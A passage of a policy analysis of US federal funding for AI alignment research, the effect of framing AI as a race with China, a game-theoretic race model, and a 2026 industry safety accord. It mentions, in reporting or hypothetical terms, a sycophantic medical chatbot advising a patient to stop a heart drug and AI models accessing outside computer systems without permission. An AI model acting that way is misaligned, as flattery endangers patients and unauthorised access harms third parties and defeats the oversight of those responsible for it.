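| What counts | Funding included | Approximate yearly total | Share of federal AI research |
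|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness of advanced models | NDIF and the two safe-systems projects mainly about generative AI, at the maximum grant of $1.5M each | $3M | 0.07% |
| All research in the two NSF lines | NDIF and all 11 safe-systems projects | $5M | 0.1% |
| Research plus testing and standards | The above and NIST's AI work | $43M | 1% |
| Anything that might count as trustworthy AI | The above and all of DARPA's core AI research | $367M | 9% |

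The broadest count is more than 100 times the narrowest. It is also the least convincing because it includes DARPA's AI research. DARPA describes trustworthiness as a focus of that research but also funds plenty of unrelated work. Leaving DARPA out entirely would make the count too low, since its SABER program is clearly robustness research, but there is no separate figure for SABER here.

The NIST institute is the hardest to classify under the narrow count because only some of its work qualifies. It tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, which is robustness research, but it also compares the coding skills of Chinese and American AI models, which is not. Counting its whole $10 million would raise the narrow total from $3 million to $13 million. The true figure is somewhere in between, but the institute has not published a breakdown of the money.

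AI Forge could change the narrow count quickly. If DARPA made five awards a year within its stated range, purely as an illustration, the cost would be:

5 × $750,000 = $3.75 million

5 × $3 million = $15 million

Even the lower figure would more than double the narrow count. A small program can make that much difference only because so little research of this kind existed before.

### Total federal spending on AI research

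NITRD published its latest figures in May 2026. They are in millions of dollars.

| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI crosscut | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The last column shows the President's request for fiscal 2026, while the others show what agencies received or expected to receive, so the apparent fall of a third is misleading. NITRD says actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed the request. Congress had also rejected the President's proposed cut to NSF four months before these figures came out, so spending in fiscal 2026 was probably higher than the request.

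Comparing requests with other requests is fairer and shows a much smaller reduction. ExecutiveGov reported an earlier request of $3.1 billion, including $1.9 billion for core AI. *We Analyzed 4,000+ AI Grants* (Griffin, 2026) puts the fiscal 2025 request at $3.3 billion. The fiscal 2026 request of $2.8 billion was about 15 percent lower than that.

The White House presents the fiscal 2026 request as supporting the Action Plan, although it sent the request to Congress before the plan was finished. The request also fits poorly with the plan's later recommendations. It would have cut core AI research funding by about 25 percent from the 2025 estimates at both DARPA and NSF, two of the three agencies chosen for the plan's interpretability program. NIST, the third agency's parent, would have received slightly more.

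By NSF's count, the administration's proposal would have cut AI funding in the computing directorate, which paid for NDIF and the safe-systems program, from $342 million in fiscal 2024 to $285 million. It would have raised AI funding in biology from $20 million to $50 million, and in the geosciences from about $2 million to $24 million. NSF's total AI budget can therefore grow while the part most likely to support alignment research shrinks.

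AI made up about 2 percent of federal research and development funding in fiscal 2025, based on the $192 billion total in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI called for $32 billion a year for AI, more than seven times AI's fiscal 2025 funding.

### The Genesis Mission

In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science under the Genesis Mission, which had no defined budget when Trump announced it in November 2025. Kovac reported that the money would pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. It would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so at least part of the pledge draws on existing budgets. Kratsios told Congress that total federal research funding would decline in 2027, which makes cuts to other research more likely.

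The $5 billion pledge is 500 times the institute's yearly ceiling and more than 300 times the cost of five AI Forge projects at $3 million each. These ratios overstate the difference in annual spending if agencies spread the money over several years. Some of it could also help alignment research indirectly, for example by paying for shared computers. Even if only 1 percent went to checking whether the new scientific models are reliable, that would be $50 million, far more than the narrow count of alignment research.

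### Britain and private funders

The British government spends about eight times as much on its AI institute as the United States does on its own, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of around $80 million a year, close to what IFP thinks the American institute needs. IFP used the British institute as one of its models, so the two figures are not independent. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

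The gap already existed in 2024, when the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* found that the United States had announced less money for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore. It argued that the comparison was worse than it looked, because the United States invests far more in AI than any of them. A country with more AI companies has more models to test. However, American agencies such as the National Nuclear Security Administration do some testing outside the institute, so its budget understates the national effort.

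Private funding is harder to measure. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the safe-systems program in 2023, half of the NIST institute's yearly ceiling. A single foundation could therefore add noticeably to federal spending on this research, though one gift is little evidence of total private funding. AI companies probably spend far more on their own safety teams, but they do not have to report that spending separately, and they would find it as hard as the government does to decide what counts.

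Public funding may still be needed even if private funding grows. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that companies spend too little on research that mostly benefits others, such as interpretability.

### Unspent money, inflation and secrecy

An agency's appropriation is a poor guide to how much work it did that year. NIST received $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed $38.2 million. It had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 authorized positions, which may explain part of the shortfall. For fiscal 2026, NIST expected to commit $70.0 million, including money left over from earlier years. Its AI appropriation rose 10 percent between the two years, while its expected commitments rose 83 percent from the 2025 level. The larger increase was mostly delayed spending, which could be mistaken for new funding resulting from the Action Plan.

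The institute's funding ceiling was $10 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, so inflation reduced its value. If the institute's costs rose by 3 percent a year, $10 million in 2026 would buy only what $9.4 million bought in 2024. The real loss may be larger, because the institute competes with AI companies for staff. The highest salary among the positions NIST wants to add is about $169,000.

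Secret spending could matter more than either. IARPA and the National Security Agency both take part in NITRD, but neither has a line in its budget tables. The 2024 memorandum's instruction to prioritize safety research covered intelligence agencies, which may have spent a great deal on it or nothing. In June 2026, Trump gave the National Security Agency a leading role in testing models' cyber abilities. If it takes over work the NIST institute used to do, publicly reported spending on AI testing could fall while the total rises.

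## How race framing changed the priorities

Race framing means presenting AI policy mainly as a contest with China that the United States must win. It became the main way of framing federal AI policy in 2025, as new alignment programs took on military purposes and the NIST institute spent more time on foreign models. There is little sign that it reduced the total amount of research, partly because Congress and agency staff had decided most of the funding for other reasons.

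### How each administration described competition

Biden also wrote in EO 14110 that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". But in section 2(h) he measured leadership partly by the "systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly", and committed the government to promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". By that standard, a better test for deceptive models would count as American leadership even if Chinese developers adopted it.

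Biden's policies were more competitive than this language. His administration relied heavily on export controls on advanced chips, as Janet Egan of the security think tank CNAS points out in *Noteworthy* (2025), its annotated edition of the Action Plan. His 2024 memorandum combined the two aims. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a summary in the AI policy database AGORA, lists safe AI development, stronger national security and global governance together.

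At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the audience (Washington Times, 2025). He argued that the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories.

Vance made four main points in his speech, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He spent much of the speech attacking European rules on online content and privacy. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025).

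None of this ruled out safety research. Vance added that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). Supporters took his speech as an argument about regulation. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his vision of "permissionless innovation", in which developers can try something new without approval. That view is compatible with funding interpretability, because a research grant does not restrict any company. Even so, an agency official who heard the speech would probably have avoided putting "safety" in the title of a new program.

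The Action Plan's introduction, published five months later, quotes Vance and begins by saying that the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House compared this race to the space race and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* called it a "winner-take-all competition between great powers".

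Yet the White House also promised to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and had a competitive reason to support research on trustworthy systems. It blamed slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly on distrust and poor understanding of the technology. If that is right, a country that can explain how its models work will get more use out of them.

### Three explanations

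There are at least three ways to explain what race framing did to alignment research. Each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Texts | Budgets | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crowds out safety research | Requests for the research disappear or weaken | Money for it falls while other AI research gains | Cuts begin soon after January 2025 |
| It redirects the research toward military reliability and foreign threats | Requests continue, with new justifications | Defense agencies gain relative to NSF | New programs follow the Action Plan |
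| It matters little, because Congress and agency staff set the money | Texts change more than programs do | Funding stays steady whatever the President wants | Programs start and end on agencies' own schedules |

The policy texts are evidence against the idea that race framing crowded out alignment research. The Action Plan has a section on interpretability, control and robustness research, and EO 14110 had nothing comparable. The Pentagon's work on "responsible AI", which had expanded under Biden, also survived, and Breaking Defense noted that the White House had apparently approved it. Crowding out better describes what happened to the rules on companies. The main policy lost in January 2025 was a reporting requirement, as Vance's hostility to regulation would suggest.

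The budgets do not clearly support crowding out either. Trump's fiscal 2026 request would have cut core AI research by about a quarter at both DARPA and NSF, including research on making AI more capable. A government that put the race first would want more of that research, so a general wish to spend less on science explains the cuts better. NSF's program on safe systems did end, but it had taken its last applications before Trump took office.

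The texts best support the view that race framing redirected alignment research toward national security. The White House justified the interpretability section of its AI Action Plan on national security grounds and put DARPA in charge of the work. Breaking Defense counted about 19 actions in the plan that involve the Defense Department. Only five concern the department's own operations, and the rest give it a prominent or leading role in work across the government. Most of AI Forge's sponsors are defense or intelligence organizations, and the NIST institute has had to examine Chinese models.

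Some of these priorities predate the race framing. Biden's executive order had already concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks without calling AI a race. AI Forge is also broader than the race framing explanation suggests, since it includes research on models that pursue the wrong goals or deceive their operators. And the fiscal 2026 request did not favor DARPA over NSF.

The evidence that race framing matters little is strongest for funding, at least through fiscal 2026. Congress gave the NIST institute the same $10 million ceiling under Trump as under Biden. DARPA and IARPA had started their programs in this area before the Action Plan. AI Forge is the main exception, because it exists to carry out the plan. NIST also cites the plan in its request to expand the institute in fiscal 2027. Presidential priorities will have visibly changed the budget if Congress approves something close to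 that request, but not if it repeats the $10 million ceiling.

Several facts fit more than one explanation:

- **DARPA's leading role** suggests redirection, but DARPA had long experience with such research and might have led the program anyway.
- **The disappearance of "safety"** from official documents is what both crowding out and redirection would predict.
- **AI Forge's slow start** could reflect low priority or ordinary bureaucratic delay.
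- **The institute's unchanged ceiling** suggests that framing matters little. But the institute also took on foreign models, which left less for its other work, as redirection would predict.

On balance, the Trump administration redirected new programs but left most existing money in place. It is harder to say how much race framing caused the redirection, because a president with no interest in China might also have wanted AI that soldiers could rely on.

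### A model of a race

The fear that racing harms safety comes mostly from thinking about developers, not research agencies. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave it a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper first released in 2013. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
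- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and a losing team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.7 and 1.5, and each knows the other's. Enmity is 0.5, so a rival's safe success is worth half as much as one's own. If the leader takes full care, its score is 1.7 − 1 = 0.7. The rival can beat that with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning this way is worth almost 0.8 to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so the rival cuts its safety and overtakes. The leader then cuts its safety a little too, and the rival responds.

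The cutting can stop once overtaking is worth no more to the rival than losing. If the leader's safety level is *s* and its lead is *d*, the rival can overtake only with a safety level below *s* − *d*. The highest level the leader can maintain is therefore given by:

*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = *d* ÷ *e* = 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. Both teams are worse off than if the leader had taken full care and the rival had let it win. The leader's expected value falls from 1 to 0.4, and the rival's from 0.5 to 0.2.

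The result depends heavily on enmity, *e*. If *e* is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If *e* is 0.25, the risk is 20 percent. In this model, a president raises *e* by persuading American companies that a Chinese victory would be intolerable. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, as can better information about everyone's capabilities. The NIST institute's public comparisons of American and Chinese models might therefore do some harm as well as good.

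Publicly funded research can work differently, because it can make safety cheaper for everyone. Suppose a university publishes a method that halves the amount by which safety slows a team. Extending the model to include this gives:

*s* = *d* ÷ (0.5 × *e*) = 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8

The risk of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent, and the leader still wins. A government that wants to win the race can therefore fund alignment research without contradicting itself, but asking its own leading company to slow down is harder to reconcile with that goal.

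The benefit depends on the kind of research. If a method made any system 0.2 safer at no cost, both teams could reduce their own safety efforts by 0.2, and the risk would still be 60 percent. The benefit also depends on who has the method. If only the leader had the one that halves the cost of safety, it could take full care without giving the rival a reason to overtake. That is an argument for secrecy, but it assumes that everyone knows who will finish first. If the rival might win, it should have the method too.

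The model is much simpler than the AI industry. Safety work does not always slow a company down, because customers prefer an assistant that follows instructions. Several developers can also succeed at once, and nobody has identified a point at which one wins and the others stop.

### The dispute over race rhetoric

Critics worry that describing AI development as a race could help start one. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They suggested framing AI development in ways that favor collaboration. The enmity term in the race model gives a reason to take this concern seriously, because a team's beliefs about its rival affect how much risk it accepts, whether or not those beliefs are true.

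Some people who want the United States to stay ahead have a different criticism. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between publicly calling for "dominance" and hoping that allies will build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and he thought partnerships that respected those governments' sovereignty would work better.

Defenders of the rhetoric reply that the competition exists whatever politicians call it. Chilukuri's colleague Caleb Withers wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in capability and usage, and that catching up should be the priority. This directly affects alignment research, since interpretability researchers outside the companies depend on open-weight models. Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI's development would unfairly help established companies and hold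 back a promising technology.

The race model also supports the defenders on one point, that a country far ahead can be careful without losing the race. Doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, the same improvement as halving enmity. But the relevant lead is over the nearest rival, which for a leading American company may well be another American company. Keeping chips from China would not widen that lead. The leader also has to use its advantage for safety, and the Action Plan did not call for this.

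### What gets less attention

A security rationale fits some alignment problems badly. Suppose a medical chatbot has learned that patients give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so it tells a patient that it is fine to stop taking a heart drug. The chatbot is misaligned, but no attacker, foreign model or military operation is involved. Biden's order named health care, finance, education, housing, law and transportation as fields where AI's mistakes could hurt people. The Action Plan uses health care mainly as an example of slow adoption.

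An AI Forge team could study why models learn to please people, and its methods might well work on the medical chatbot. But the team would have to demonstrate them on a problem that matters to defense sponsors. Nobody in the program is responsible for finding out how often chatbots mislead patients, or which patients they harm.

Open publication suffers more directly. Trump assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to write the voluntary testing framework (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The framework was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish it and develop it openly. The NIST institute also reportedly paused its public reports.

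According to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. If a model there ignores an instruction or hides a mistake, the record will probably be classified too, so outside researchers would not learn how models fail in the settings that the Action Plan used to justify their research. AI Forge is a partial exception, since DARPA wants universities to share their results.

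International work has also changed. The first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration with 28 signatories that focused heavily on safety. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 emphasized security and voluntary, industry-led measures, and MeriTalk noted that this was close to the Trump administration's position. Michael Kratsios led the American delegation, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of his speech. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide published that month, describes the United States and China as moving further apart.

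International agreements are hard to enforce, and Biden's promise to work with competitors did not produce a treaty. But shared tests and agreed warning signs are easier to develop when other governments take part, and these measures could give each side some reason to believe the other is being careful.

### The September 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a later test of these priorities. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed several incidents in which models got into outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organizations' systems without permission.

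The companies agreed that developers of leading models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
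4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December, the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

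Unlike the Action Plan, the accord uses "alignment" in the sense that researchers do. It also treats unintended hacking by American models as a danger in itself. The redirection explanation doesn't fit this well, because the danger is neither foreign nor specifically military. Crowding out doesn't fit well either, since Trump was still calling for American dominance when he signed. The incidents probably explain why alignment got onto the agenda better than any theory of competition does.

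Security officials still oversee the effort. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force that later agreed on the deadlines with the companies.

The accord places safety work inside the companies. It creates no regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers is a government agency or a public research program. Keeping the work there is practical because company staff can examine weights and training records that outsiders never see. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices, so some useful methods may spread among them. But university researchers gain no money or access, and a company could meet every deadline without publishing anything about its models.

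In the race model, the accord is a promise by six rivals not to cut safety in order to win. Each would benefit from breaking the promise while the others kept it, and Chinese developers have made no such promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

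On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have pressed those warnings harder. But under the accord, if executives ignored an auditor, the auditor would take the complaint to a committee of the company's own board.
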